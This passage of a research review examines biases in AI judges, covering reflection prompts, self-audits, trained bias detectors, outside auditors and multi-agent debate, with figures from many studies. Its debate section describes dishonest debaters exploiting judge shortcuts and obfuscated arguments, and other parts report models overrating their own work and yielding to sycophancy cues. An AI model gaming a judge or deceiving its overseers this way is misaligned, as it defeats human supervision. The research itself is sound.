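The paper's headline gains from reflection, up to 10% on preference data and 16% on factual data, are the averages in the first and last rows, in percentage points. The last row is the best evidence that the prompt works, because fake authority lowered the judges' chemistry scores by 16 points and reflection reversed the entire drop.

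Other gains in the table are harder to attribute to reduced bias. The false majority did not lower average accuracy on chemistry, yet reflection raised it by eight points. Either thinking more carefully made the judges better at chemistry, or the figures are noisy. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on chemistry without any cue was 0.76 in the majority test, 0.91 in the authority test and 0.95 in a third test. Its 11-point gain from reflection in the majority test, from 0.81 to 0.92, is smaller than that 19-point spread.

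The worked examples raise a different doubt, because they may replace the old shortcut with a new one. On preference pairs, they raised accuracy to 0.74 and 0.78, well above its level without a cue. But in the published examples for these two biases, the endorsed answer is always wrong. A judge can learn from this to reject whatever the majority or the expert supports, which is enough to find the right answer when there are only two responses.

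Reflection also failed in several cases. With fake authority on preference pairs, GPT-4o's accuracy dropped from 0.72 to 0.66 and DeepSeek-V3's from 0.63 to 0.58. With an irrelevant sentence attached to the right answer in chemistry, Llama 3.3-70B's accuracy dropped from 0.43 to 0.36. Reflection did little to reduce position bias. On preference pairs, the judges were four points more accurate when the right response came second than when it came first, and the gap grew to nine points with the reflection prompt.

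Wang and colleagues conclude that reflection suits reasoning models best, but their averages support this only weakly. On chemistry questions with fake authority, the two reasoning models gained 15.5 points from reflection and the three ordinary models gained 16. On chemistry questions with a false majority, both groups gained a little under eight. The reasoning models did gain more on preference pairs with a false majority, 12 points compared with about eight, but two models are a small basis for a general rule.

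The closest test on a newer model is the general self-audit of Claude Opus 4.6. Like the 2025 prompt, it didn't name a bias and had uneven results, but it helped with position bias, where the 2025 prompt did not. The difference may be due to the separate critique or to the newer model.

### Judges that reward the appearance of reflection

In the same experiments, the DeepSeek judges tended to favour the response that came last, a shortcut that complicates the case for relying on reflection. On one set of preference pairs, DeepSeek-R1 was right 60% of the time when the better response came first and 85% of the time when it came second. For DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, the figures were 39% and 93%. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3-70B tended to favour the first response on the same set.

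Wang and colleagues suspected that the DeepSeek models treated the first response as a step in an argument and the second as its conclusion, because their training texts often put long reasoning before a final answer. To test this, the researchers inserted the phrase "wait, wait, wait... let me think about it" between the two responses. The phrase adds no information about either response, but the judges shifted further towards the second. The researchers call this "superficial reflection bias".

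*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) has since included the phrase in a wider benchmark for judges. The benchmark puts the better response first and the phrase after it, so a judge that is swayed by the cue picks the worse response.

In a self-audit, the judge reads a much longer piece of reflective text just before its final verdict. If a judge gives weight to text because it looks like careful thought, it may follow a poor critique as readily as a good one. In experiments by Yin and colleagues, the critiques helped far more often than they hurt, which suggests that their content mattered. A direct check would be to give the judge a critique of the same length and tone that makes no valid point, and count how many verdicts change.

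## The view that a different model should check the judge

The self-audit did not correct most of the errors Claude Opus 4.6 made on invented citations. One possible reason, besides the wording of the critic's prompt, is that the critic and the judge were the same model, so whatever made a citation persuasive to the judge may also have made the verdict look reasonable to the critic. Supporters of outside auditors conclude that the critic should be a different model, preferably from another developer.

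Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Models*, compare this with the "bias blind spot" that Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross described in 2002, which is people's tendency to notice biases in others more readily than in themselves. The comparison is a reason to run the experiment, but it is not evidence about AI judges. An outside model is also not necessarily independent, because two models from different companies may have learned from much of the same text.

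### Self-bias in repeated refinement

Older evidence comes from self-refinement, in which a model writes something, criticises it and rewrites it, often several times. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, studied this in six models, including GPT-4, all of them now out of date. They define self-bias as the average gap between the score a model gives its own text and the score the text deserves:

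Bias = (1/n) Σ (E[θ̂_i] − θ_i)

Here n is the number of texts, E[θ̂_i] is the model's expected score for text i, and θ_i is the true quality of that text, ideally as rated by a human. A positive value means the model overrates its own work.

In one experiment, the models translated sentences from four languages into English and refined each translation ten times. A perfect translation scores 0, and each minor error subtracts one point and each major error five, down to a minimum of −25. For each of three models, a graduate student rated 50 Yoruba-to-English translations from before the first refinement and 50 from after the tenth. The translations did not measurably improve, but GPT-4's self-bias rose from 8.06 to 14.6, Gemini's from 9.62 to 17.6 and GPT-3.5's from 19.6 to 21.9.

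One source sentence describes four-month-old mice that used to be diabetic and no longer are. GPT-4 first translated it as four non-diabetic rats that had developed diabetes, and both the human rater and GPT-4 scored the translation −11. After two refinements, the translation still contained these errors. The human score was still −11, but GPT-4 now gave it a perfect 0.

Part of this growth may come from how the procedure selects versions, regardless of who wrote them. It keeps a new version only if the model scores it higher than the last one. Because scores contain random error, the versions it keeps are more likely to be ones the model has overrated, and repeating this selection for ten rounds pushes the scores up. A different model's scores would probably rise too. Xu and colleagues did find that accurate outside feedback reduced the bias, which supports using an outside auditor if that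 auditor is accurate. Larger models also showed less bias.

### A detector trained on judges' mistakes

Yang, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge*, trained an auditor specifically for this job, the Reasoning-based Bias Detector (RBD). They doubted that a prompt could remove deep-rooted biases, and retraining the judge is not an option for users of closed models. Their detector works alongside a judge and leaves the judge itself unchanged. They built it in four steps:

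1. They prepared about 500 items for each of four biases, in an ordinary and a biased version. For verbosity, the biased version cuts the right answer to a mathematics problem down to the bare number, while the wrong answer keeps its full working. For the bandwagon effect, it adds a claim that 90% of people prefer the wrong response. For sentiment, it makes the right option sound sad or frustrated and the wrong ones cheerful. For position, it swaps the two responses.
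2. A judge gave its verdict on both versions. If it was right on the ordinary version and wrong on the biased one, the label was "yes", meaning biased. Otherwise the label was "no", even if the judge was wrong both times.
3. A second model, the teacher, read the biased version and the verdict and explained whether the verdict was biased. The researchers kept the explanation only if its conclusion matched the label.
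4. They trained smaller reasoning models on the roughly 1,670 explanations that remained.

The labels come from comparing the judge's verdicts with and without the shortcut, which a self-audit does not do. In use, however, the detector sees only one verdict, as the critic in a self-audit does.

The detector writes out its reasoning and ends with "yes" or "no". It names a possible bias, compares the responses, and assesses how prone this particular judge is to the bias. In one case, it mentions that GPT-4o-mini is a small model and may therefore rely on majority opinion. If the detector answers "no", the verdict is final. If it answers "yes", the judge reads the reasoning and decides again. This repeats until the detector answers "no" or the process reaches a set number of rounds.

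The table gives results for five of the eight judges with RBD-8B, the eight-billion-weight version. The figures are accuracy when a cue is present, except for position, where they are the share of pairs the judge got right in both orders.

| Judge | Verbosity | Position | Bandwagon | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.716 → 0.912 | 0.544 → 0.610 | 0.518 → 0.588 | 0.824 → 0.852 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.760 → 0.964 | 0.524 → 0.594 | 0.558 → 0.670 | 0.814 → 0.872 |
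| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.226 → 0.870 | 0.598 → 0.639 | 0.596 → 0.688 | 0.695 → 0.830 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.202 → 0.920 | 0.346 → 0.434 | 0.346 → 0.540 | 0.644 → 0.866 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 0.619 → 0.937 | 0.558 → 0.664 | 0.663 → 0.719 | 0.874 → 0.899 |
| Average gain in points, all eight judges | +37.2 | +7.2 | +9.9 | +8.5 |

A bias warning helped much less than the detector. On verbosity, the warning raised Llama 3.1-70B's accuracy from 0.562 to 0.576, while the detector raised it to 0.940.

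Some of the verbosity gains are too large to come from removing a bias alone. A judge that stops responding to length should be about as accurate on the biased pairs as on the ordinary ones. GPT-4o was, with 92.0% on the ordinary pairs and 91.2% on the biased pairs with the detector's help. But Llama 3.1-8B was right on only 47.4% of the ordinary pairs and reached 92.0% on the biased ones. The detector probably solved the mathematics problems in its reasoning, so the judge received solutions as well as criticism. This would help explain why GPT-4o's accuracy on verbosity rose only to 76.4% when it received the detector's "yes" or "no" without the reasoning.

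The detector could also have learned to pick the shorter answer, because the shorter answer is always right in the biased set. Yang and colleagues checked this with a set in which the longer answer is always right. A detector trained only on the labels got every case wrong, while the one trained on explanations remained accurate.

RBD-8B helped much less on LLMBar and JudgeBench, two benchmarks built by other researchers, where it raised average accuracy by one to two points. The largest version, RBD-14B, added between 4.6 and 11.1 points.

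False alarms are also a problem. In a test where half the verdicts were biased, RBD-8B caught 78% of the biased ones and wrongly flagged about 14% of the unbiased ones. Biased verdicts are usually rarer than that. With a false majority in the prompt, they made up an average of 12.5% across the eight judges. If the detector's error rates stayed the same, it would correctly flag about 98 of 1,000 such verdicts and wrongly flag about 126. A judge can ignore a false alarm, and GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 were among those most likely to keep a verdict that the detector had flagged. Yang and colleagues call this stubbornness, but the judge may sometimes have been right.

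### How the detector did in an independent test

Yin and colleagues replaced the critic in their self-audit with the detector RBD-8B and kept the prompts the same. The table shows how many percentage points this added to or took from each judge's score under the ordinary prompt. The detector's training covered the first four biases but not the last three.

| Bias | Claude Opus 4.6 | gpt-oss-120b | Gemma 4 26B A4B |
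|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | +3.8 | +2.2 | +13.0 |
| Position | −5.4 | −3.8 | −23.3 |
| Bandwagon | +1.0 | +3.0 | +2.4 |
| Sentiment | +1.2 | +2.0 | +3.4 |
| Authority | +2.4 | +6.4 | +10.8 |
| Confidence | 0.0 | −1.0 | −1.2 |
| Formatting | −2.6 | −1.2 | −2.6 |

On the three new biases, the detector made the judge worse in five of nine cases, made no difference in one, and helped in three, all of them on authority bias. The five losses were small, between 5 and 13 verdicts out of 500.

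The damage on position bias is more serious, because the detector had been trained on that bias. Gemma's consistency fell from 0.837 to 0.604. The detector examines each order separately, so it can flag one verdict and pass the other. If the judge then changes only the flagged verdict, a consistent pair becomes inconsistent. The training data may also have included too few positive examples, since only 67 of the 416 for position were labeled "yes". Yang and colleagues had reported gains on position, but with older judges and a measure that counts only pairs the judge gets right in both orders.

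The self-audit beat the detector in 20 of the 21 combinations of judge and bias, all except gpt-oss-120b on verbosity. This weakens the claim that an outside critic is better simply because it is outside, but the critics differed greatly in ability. RBD-8B is a small model built on early-2025 technology, and Claude Opus 4.6 is a frontier model from 2026. Yin and colleagues also accept that a detector trained on the new biases would probably do better.

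### Auditors that read the judge's reasoning

Chain-of-Models does without a specially trained detector. Wang and colleagues, some of whom had tested the reflection prompt a year earlier, designed it for developers who have to keep a particular judge, for example because of its cost or a contract, and want to correct its errors. It works like this:

1. The first model receives a question with a misleading cue, such as a line claiming that 87% of respondents chose a certain wrong option. It writes out its reasoning and gives an answer.
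2. The auditor receives the same prompt, including the cue, along with the first model's full reasoning and answer. Its instructions are to review another analyst's reasoning and make the final decision. They do not mention bias.
3. The auditor's answer replaces the first one. In a longer chain, a third model reviews the auditor's reasoning in the same way.

The auditor isn't warned about cues because in practice nobody knows in advance which prompts contain one, and a warning could skew its decision. It is given the first model's reasoning because the answer alone doesn't show how that model went wrong. In one example, a history question asks what a movement of American farmers achieved. DeepSeek-R1 worked out that the movement wanted to regulate the railroads, which was the right answer, and that the abolition of child labour came later. It then switched to child labour after reading that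 a Harvard professor had chosen it. An auditor can see this switch in the reasoning trace, but the critic in Yin and colleagues' self-audit was given only the verdict.

In the main experiment, Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from Alibaba, answered exam questions in mathematics, chemistry, history and psychology, and five other models took turns as its auditor. The cues included a false majority, a fake authority, an irrelevant paragraph (distraction) and a wrong opinion from the user (sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the person asking). There were 200 questions for each cue. In the table, the figure in brackets is the auditor's accuracy when it answered alone.

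| Auditor | Bandwagon | Authority | Distraction | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Qwen2.5-72B alone) | 0.830 | 0.665 | 0.955 | 0.655 |
| GPT-4o | 0.887 (0.810) | 0.828 (0.780) | 0.940 (0.935) | 0.640 (0.595) |
| GLM-5 | 0.575 (0.725) | 0.715 (0.590) | 0.930 (0.895) | 0.890 (0.885) |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 0.725 (0.865) | 0.620 (0.755) | 0.905 (0.950) | 0.825 (0.815) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.415 (0.775) | 0.585 (0.505) | 0.790 (0.935) | 0.690 (0.625) |
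| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.400 (0.875) | 0.500 (0.820) | 0.805 (0.970) | 0.715 (0.880) |

Kimi-K2.5 was the most resistant model on three of the four cues when it worked alone, but it scored only 0.400 on the bandwagon cue when it audited Qwen's answers. It would have scored 0.830 by repeating those answers and about 0.875 by ignoring them. The audit therefore created errors that neither model made alone. Wang and colleagues conclude that resisting a cue and correcting another model's reasoning are separate abilities.

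It is unclear what went wrong. The auditor may see the cue twice, in the prompt and again in Qwen's reasoning, which could make it more persuasive. The published audit prompt also calls for an answer of "A or B", although the exam questions have more than two options. If the researchers used this prompt for the exam questions, some auditors may have made errors because of the format, but that cannot explain why Kimi did twice as well on distraction as on bandwagon.

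A chain of six models gave a similar result. With Qwen first and Kimi last, accuracy on bandwagon bias was 0.390. With the order reversed, it was 0.835, about the same as Qwen alone, so the five extra models did not improve accuracy. The result depended heavily on which model came last.

GPT-4o's audits are the best evidence that an outside audit can work. On bandwagon and authority bias, they were more accurate than either GPT-4o or Qwen alone. But on sycophancy, auditing with GPT-4o was slightly worse than no audit. GLM-5 was the best auditor there, scoring 0.890, but it scored 0.885 without seeing Qwen's answer, so the audit added little to what GLM-5 could do alone.

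The most different model was not the best auditor either. Wang and colleagues used responses to five test prompts to estimate how differently the models behave. Kimi was the furthest from Qwen, at 0.121, while GPT-4o was at 0.065, about as close as two models from the same family.

### Choosing an auditor for each bias

Since no auditor was best on every cue, Wang and colleagues choose one per bias with a score:

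score = 0.2d + 0.3r + 0.5e

Here d is the auditor's distance from the first model, r is its accuracy alone under the cue, and e is the accuracy of the two models together on a set of calibration questions. On the authority cue, GPT-4o scores 0.2 × 0.065 + 0.3 × 0.780 + 0.5 × 0.825 = 0.660, and Kimi scores 0.2 × 0.121 + 0.3 × 0.820 + 0.5 × 0.520 = 0.530. Without the last term, Kimi would score highest on every cue, and average accuracy would fall to 0.660.

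The researchers calibrated the selector on half the questions and tested it on the other half. It reached an average accuracy of 0.884, compared with 0.824 when GPT-4o did every audit and 0.805 with no audit. The whole advantage over GPT-4o comes from sycophancy, where the selector switched to GLM-5 and scored 0.870 instead of 0.630. Kimi alone averaged 0.886 on all the questions. A developer who can replace the judge could therefore expect about the same accuracy from a single call to a better model.

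The selector also has to know which bias is present. This was easy in the experiments because the cues followed fixed templates, so a keyword search could find them all. Biases are harder to identify in real prompts. A keyword search can't detect position or length bias, two of the most common shortcuts in AI judges, and Chain-of-Models doesn't test either one.

Most of the experiments also have the models answer exam questions, which isn't judging in the usual sense. Only the sycophancy cue is tested on pairs of responses. In that test, Qwen agreed with the preference labels 25.5% of the time when the user had stated the opposite preference. GPT-4o's audits raised this to 53.0%, a large gain but still close to the 50% expected by chance.

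Wang and colleagues conclude that the auditor has to be a different model from the judge, but they never tested this against a chain in which a model reviews its own reasoning. In their main same-family chain, Qwen2.5-7B answers and the stronger Qwen2.5-72B audits, whereas GPT-4o audited a different first model. The same-family chain scored lower than the GPT-4o chain on authority (0.740 against 0.828) but higher on sycophancy (0.725 against 0.640).

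One published example also departs from the stated design. GPT-4o corrects a verdict by GPT-4o-mini, but the prompt it receives omits the false majority and includes a note that the earlier reasoning may contain biases. The omission and the note both make the auditor's task easier. The paper does not make clear whether any reported scores come from such runs.

### Whether it matters whose verdict the critic reviews

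A judge might also fail to correct itself because it is too lenient with its own work. Yin and colleagues tested this on Claude Opus 4.6 by telling the critic in its prompt either that the verdict was its own or that it came from a different model, and keeping everything else the same. The final scores differed by 0.8 percentage points on position bias and by at most 0.4 points on the other six biases.

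This rules out favouritism by label, at least for this judge and procedure, but not shared blind spots, because Claude was the critic in both versions. If Claude tends to overlook the influence of an invented citation, it will do so whether the prompt attributes the verdict to Claude or to another model, and the two scores will match. To find a shared blind spot, researchers would have to keep the verdicts and prompt the same and compare Claude's critiques with those of a different model of similar ability. The retest of RBD-8B used a different critic, but one of different ability.

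Labelling work as a model's own may also be a poor way to trigger favouritism. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Attribution Bias* that telling a model a piece of work was its own had little effect on its ratings of code and other actions. The ratings became more lenient when the work appeared in the model's own earlier turn of the conversation, and changing the label cannot reveal this effect. Yin and colleagues' critic prompt may have avoided the effect by presenting the verdict as text to review. It could still occur when a developer asks a judge to reconsider in the same conversation.

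## The view that judges should argue before deciding

An outside auditor usually gives its criticism once and nobody challenges it, so a poor criticism can overturn a good verdict. Supporters of debate want each model to give reasons that another model can challenge.

Researchers use "debate" for two arrangements. In a judge discussion, several judges look at the same responses, form their own verdicts and try to persuade one another. In an advocate debate, two models argue for opposite answers, and a separate judge decides between them. The survey *When AIs Judge AIs* (2025) groups debate, discussion and voting together as multi-agent judging, but the reasons for using them differ.

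Supporters of judge discussion believe a shortcut is easier to challenge once a judge has to defend it. A judge that prefers the longer answer will probably call it "thorough", and another judge can then ask what the extra sentences add. Supporters also expect that judges with different leanings won't be swayed by the same cue. Soumik's judges did differ on padding, but four of the five strongly favoured markdown, so a panel of those four might have no judge to object to that preference.

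In advocate debate, each answer has a defender instructed to expose the faults in the other answer. The judge only has to recognise a good objection, which should be easier than finding the faults alone.

### An illustration with a padded answer

This invented example follows a common form of judge discussion described in *Judging with Many Minds* (2025). A judge gives a verdict, and a critic responds to it. The critic's prompt encourages it to reach a different verdict. The judge's verdict at the end of the exchange is final.

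Suppose a user asks whether an unopened tin of tomatoes has to go in the fridge. Response 1 is "No, a cool, dry cupboard is fine." Response 2 is 150 words long and recommends a cool, dry cupboard only at the end, after saying that food storage matters, describing what tins are made of, and praising the user for asking.

The judge first picks Response 2 because it is more thorough. The critic goes through Response 2 sentence by sentence and objects that only the last sentence answers the question, that it gives the same advice as Response 1, and that the user would lose nothing without the rest. The judge looks for a useful fact that appears only in Response 2, finds none, and changes its verdict to Response 1.

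The objection works because the judge can check it against the text. If the critic had only said that short answers are better, the judge would have swapped one shortcut for another. Telling the critic to disagree is also risky. If the judge had first picked Response 1, the same critic might have argued that Response 2 was more thorough and introduced the bias it was supposed to remove. The tests in *Judging with Many Minds* suggest that debate can amplify bias.

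### Peer Rank and Peer Discussion

In *PRD*, Li, Patel and Du (2023) took inspiration from classrooms where students mark one another's work. They proposed two methods, Peer Rank and Peer Discussion, but only Peer Discussion involves exchanging arguments.

Peer Rank is a weighted vote. Every model answers a set of questions and also reviews pairs of answers, including its own. Each model then gets a score:

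score_c = Σ α_r W_r^c

Here W_r^c is the share of comparisons that model c wins according to reviewer r, with a tie counting as half a win, and α_r is that reviewer's weight. All reviewers start with the same weight. Each round rescales the scores so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1, then divides each by their total to get the new weights. For example, scores of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 become 1, 0.5 and 0, which gives weights of 0.67, 0.33 and 0. The calculation repeats until the weights settle.

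The method assumes that models that write good answers also judge well. On 80 open-ended questions, the weighted panel agreed with human preferences 67.3% of the time, compared with 64.3% for GPT-4 alone. But Claude received 37.7% of the weight because it wrote the second-best answers, even though it was a less accurate reviewer than GPT-3.5 (60.7% compared with 62.1%). The panel rated GPT-4's answers less favorably than GPT-4 did, giving them a win rate of 80.2% instead of 85.6%. Human reviewers gave them 82.2%.

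Peer Discussion works on one pair of answers at a time:

1. Two reviewers compare the answers separately. Each writes an explanation and ends with the number of the answer it prefers.
2. Both reviewers receive the question, the two answers and both reviews. The review by the discussion's leader comes first.
3. The leader says whether it is keeping or changing its choice, and why. The other reviewer reads this and replies in the same way.
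4. They take turns, up to a limit of four. The verdict is the answer they agree on, and most pairs of reviewers had agreed by the fourth turn.

The prompts tell the reviewers to look for unsupported claims, to check whether the answer deals with the question, and to consider its coherence.

The table shows how often the reviewers chose the same answer as human experts on 140 questions that call for long answers. Discussion leaders were chosen at random. The last three rows pair a model with itself at a higher temperature setting, which makes its output more varied.

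| Reviewers | Accuracy of each alone | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and Claude | 0.729, 0.671 | 0.740 |
| GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 | 0.729, 0.579 | 0.736 |
| GPT-3.5 and Claude | 0.579, 0.671 | 0.693 |
| GPT-4 and GPT-4 | 0.729, 0.757 | 0.786 |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-3.5 | 0.579, 0.650 | 0.686 |
| Claude and Claude | 0.664, 0.707 | 0.693 |

Discussion helped the weaker reviewer most. The gain over the better reviewer was small, about two questions for GPT-4 and Claude. The two largest gains over the better reviewer came when GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each held a discussion with itself, which is some evidence against the claim that discussion works because models have different leanings. With so few questions, though, the ranking of these gains could easily change.

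Unlike many later researchers, Li and colleagues measured shortcuts as well as agreement with people. On some questions, judges compared an answer by a person with one by GPT-3. Human judges preferred the GPT-3 answer 58.7% of the time. GPT-3.5, from the same family, preferred it 72.5% of the time before discussion and 62.2% afterwards. Claude, from a different company, went from 63.8% to 60.3%. Since Claude also started above the human figure, self-preference can't explain all of the excess.

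The starting figure for GPT-3.5 is doubtful too. In a breakdown by position, GPT-3.5 chose the GPT-3 answer 73.7% of the time when that answer came first and 59.5% when it came second. If the two groups were the same size, as the human figures imply, the average is about 67%, and discussion lowered the rate by four or five points instead of ten.

In the same breakdown, discussion reduced GPT-3.5's position bias, with the gap between the two orders falling from 14.2 to 8.6 points. For Claude and GPT-4, the gap was already under two points before any discussion.

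The discussions also had an order effect, because the reviewer that spoke first tended to keep its original choice. When two reviewers disagreed at the start, GPT-4 never changed its choice if it spoke first, and Claude did so only twice. GPT-4 was the least likely to change its choice overall. This helps when the strongest reviewer is right, but it is harmful when that reviewer has relied on a shortcut, because the weaker one is unlikely to persuade it.

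### ChatEval and different roles

In *ChatEval*, Chan, Chen and colleagues (2023) used the same model for every judge in a group and gave each judge a role, such as a critic or a member of the general public. They tried three ways of organising the conversation. In the first, the judges spoke one by one, each reading everything the others had said so far. In the second, they all spoke at the same time, so that nobody had the advantage of going first. In the third, they also spoke at the same time, but another model summarised each round for them. The judges did not have to agree, and the group's verdict was the majority vote for comparisons and the average for scores.

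The main test used 80 open-ended questions, each with one answer from ChatGPT and one from Vicuna-13B, a small open model. With two judges and two rounds, agreement with the human majority rose from 53.8% to 60.0% (five questions) for ChatGPT judges and from 61.3% to 63.8% (two questions) for GPT-4 judges. Human annotators agreed with the majority 71.7% of the time on average.

In Chan and colleagues' experiments, discussion improved ChatGPT's accuracy only when the judges had different roles. When both judges had the same role, accuracy was 53.8%, exactly what it had been without discussion. The models ran at temperature 0, where a model's output hardly varies, so two judges with the same prompt were unlikely to disagree. Li, Patel and Du used a higher temperature, which may be why GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 improved after discussion with copies of themselves, even without different roles.

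Speaking one by one worked best, with 60% accuracy compared with 55% for the other two formats. Accuracy was slightly higher with three or four roles (62.5%) than with two, but fell when a fifth was added. More rounds did not clearly improve accuracy, which Chan and colleagues attribute to the growing length of the conversation.

One discussion published in *ChatEval* resembles the tomato example. Two responses gave similar advice about stress, and a judge called Alice preferred the second because it was more detailed. Bob pointed out that the first was more concise, and Carol thought the two equally valuable. The group settled on a tie, as the human annotators had. But the second response contained a few extra techniques, so Alice's preference was not necessarily verbosity bias. *ChatEval* measures agreement with people and does not test any shortcut separately.

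### A later system with seven judges

In newer work, the judges often revise their verdicts over many rounds. In *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model judge each item independently. The copies then read the whole discussion so far and judged again, repeating this until all seven agreed. If they still disagreed after ten rounds, the majority decided.

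Hu and colleagues also offer a proof that such a discussion is more accurate than a vote on the judges' first answers. They assume that each task has a correct interpretation, which they call a concept, and that judges who have found it are more likely to answer correctly. After reading the other responses, a judge updates its belief in an interpretation θ:

P(θ | x, z₁ … z_n) ∝ P(x | θ) · P(θ) · Π P(z_j | θ)

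Here x is the task, z_j is the response of judge j, and P(θ) is the judge's prior belief. Every response that fits an interpretation makes the judge more confident in it. If at least one judge starts with the correct interpretation, its response can move the others toward that interpretation.

The multiplication in this formula treats the responses as independent evidence. Suppose a vote for the longer answer is twice as likely when that answer is better. Seven independent votes for it would then multiply the odds that it is better by 2⁷, or 128. But if all seven judges voted for it because they all prefer longer answers, their votes together are worth little more than one vote, and a judge that multiplies the odds by 128 will be far too confident. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the independence assumption may fail when judges copy one another or share strong biases, so the proof offers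 little reassurance about shared shortcuts.

The table gives accuracy in percent for a single judge and after discussion.

| Judge | BIG-Bench | JudgeBench | LLMBar | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 81.7 → 82.3 | 63.7 → 68.1 | 76.7 → 81.8 | 69.5 → 74.3 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 78.7 → 74.0 | 58.0 → 58.9 | 59.7 → 62.6 | 50.8 → 55.3 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 74.4 → 72.2 | 58.3 → 59.7 | 65.6 → 69.8 | 59.8 → 58.5 |
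| Gemma 3-4B | 69.8 → 71.1 | 55.6 → 56.7 | 58.0 → 58.8 | 40.4 → 41.6 |

Accuracy rose in 13 of the 16 cases, but many of the gains are smaller than the reported error margins of about two to four points. Some of the improvement comes from asking seven times instead of once, since a plain vote beat the single judge in 12 cases. Gemini, the strongest of the four, gained about five points on LLMBar and TruthfulQA. Llama and Qwen lost accuracy on BIG-Bench, where Hu and colleagues suggest the judges mostly agreed from the start and had little to gain from debate.

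On JudgeBench, the seven judges began with different opinions. By the second round, usually either all seven were right or all seven were wrong. Agreement after discussion is therefore weak evidence that the verdict is correct.

The "stability detection" in the title is a rule for ending the discussion early. After each round, it estimates the distribution of the judges' accuracy across the whole set of items and compares it with the previous round's. The discussion ends when the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions stays below 0.05 for two consecutive rounds. On the four benchmarks in the table, the rule ended discussion after four to seven rounds and lowered accuracy by at most about one point. Because the rule uses the number of correct verdicts, a developer would need labelled examples to set the number of rounds.

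The main results are all accuracies. They don't show whether discussion made the judges less sensitive to order, length or any other shortcut.

### Advocates before a judge

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) introduced the idea of advocate debate in *AI safety via debate* as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Two systems argue for opposite answers in front of a judge. Irving and his coauthors hoped that lies would be easier to refute than the truth, so that honesty would be the best strategy for a skilled debater.

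Their theory treats the judge as limited but free of error, which an AI judge with shortcuts is not. A debater could learn to win by exploiting those shortcuts, for example by citing impressive sources. Later researchers identified another difficulty, which *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) calls the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can build an argument so long and complicated that an honest opponent has no short reply.

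Newer systems differ in how strictly they require advocates to defend their sides. In *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), a critic and a defender receive a shared rubric, then argue about whether a response is safe. A final judge reads the debate and gives a score. The debater prompt in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) assigns each model an answer to defend but also tells it to accept valid points from its opponent.

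*Debate, Deliberate, Decide (D3)* (Harrasse, Bandi and Bandi, 2024) describes a system modelled on a courtroom. In the version that is cheaper to run, three advocates write short arguments for each response, and the system merges these into one defence per response. A judge scores the two defences. Five jurors with different roles, such as a social worker and a retired professor of ethics, then read the full transcript and vote. In the slower version, one advocate per response argues for up to five rounds and gets feedback from the judge after each round.

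The published prompts limit each advocate to 80 or 100 words. This could reduce verbosity bias, because a padded response can't get a longer defence than a concise one. The jurors also see the responses themselves, though, so length could still influence them. The abstract mentions a reduction in verbosity bias, but the paper describes bias audits only for position and self-preference.

With GPT-4 Turbo (long since superseded) in every role, accuracy on MT-Bench rose from 72.5% for a single judge to 85.1% with the cheaper version and 86.3% with the slower one. With Llama 3-70B in every role, the cheaper version raised accuracy only from 68.3% to 73.9%.

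Harrasse and colleagues did measure one shortcut. The consistency rate after a change of order rose from 81.7% with one juror to 90.1% with five, and to 94.8% when the five had different roles. The jury therefore accounts for most of this gain, and it is unclear whether the advocates contributed anything. One juror without a role matched a single judge without a debate, with an accuracy of 72.5% and a kappa of 0.45. Either the debate added nothing until more jurors joined, or the one-juror figures come from a judge that never saw a debate.

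### When debate helps a weaker judge

Earlier experiments on advocate debate often used reading passages that the debaters could see and the judge could not. Debate can help in such experiments simply because the debaters quote the evidence the judge is missing. An AI judge that compares two responses usually has both in full, and in that situation a 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues found little or no benefit from debate.

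Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, returned to this situation with newer models. They asked whether a weaker judge can tell if a stronger model's answer is correct. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a model has to work out a rule and produce the right grid. A program can check these answers, so the researchers knew the correct verdict in every case. Each debate went as follows:

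1. A model called the proposer solves the task.
2. A critic, running on the same model as the proposer, reads the solution and declares whether it agrees or disagrees.
3. The two give speeches in two rounds. They speak at the same time, so each can respond only to speeches from the round before.
4. The weaker judge reads the task, the solution and the speeches, and labels the solution correct or incorrect.

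The critic is free to agree with the proposer, so no model has to defend a position it would reject. In the 2018 proposal, by contrast, the two sides always oppose each other. The comparison condition is "consultancy", in which the proposer argues for its solution without a critic.

They measured the judge with macro-F1, which is the average of two F1 scores, one for the verdict "correct" and one for "incorrect":

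F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

For the verdict "incorrect", TP is the number of wrong solutions the judge rejects, FP the number of right solutions it rejects, and FN the number of wrong solutions it accepts. Macro-F1 helps to detect a judge that accepts everything. If 70% of solutions are right, such a judge has an accuracy of 70% but a macro-F1 of only 0.41, the average of its F1 scores of 0.82 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect".

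In the table, the gain is the difference in macro-F1 between debate and consultancy, in percentage points. The last column shows how often the judge did its own checking when it reached a correct verdict, with the consultancy figure first and the debate figure second.

| Debaters and judge | Task | Gain from debate | Judge checked for itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, judge Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
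| Gemini 3.1 Pro, judge Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, judge Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
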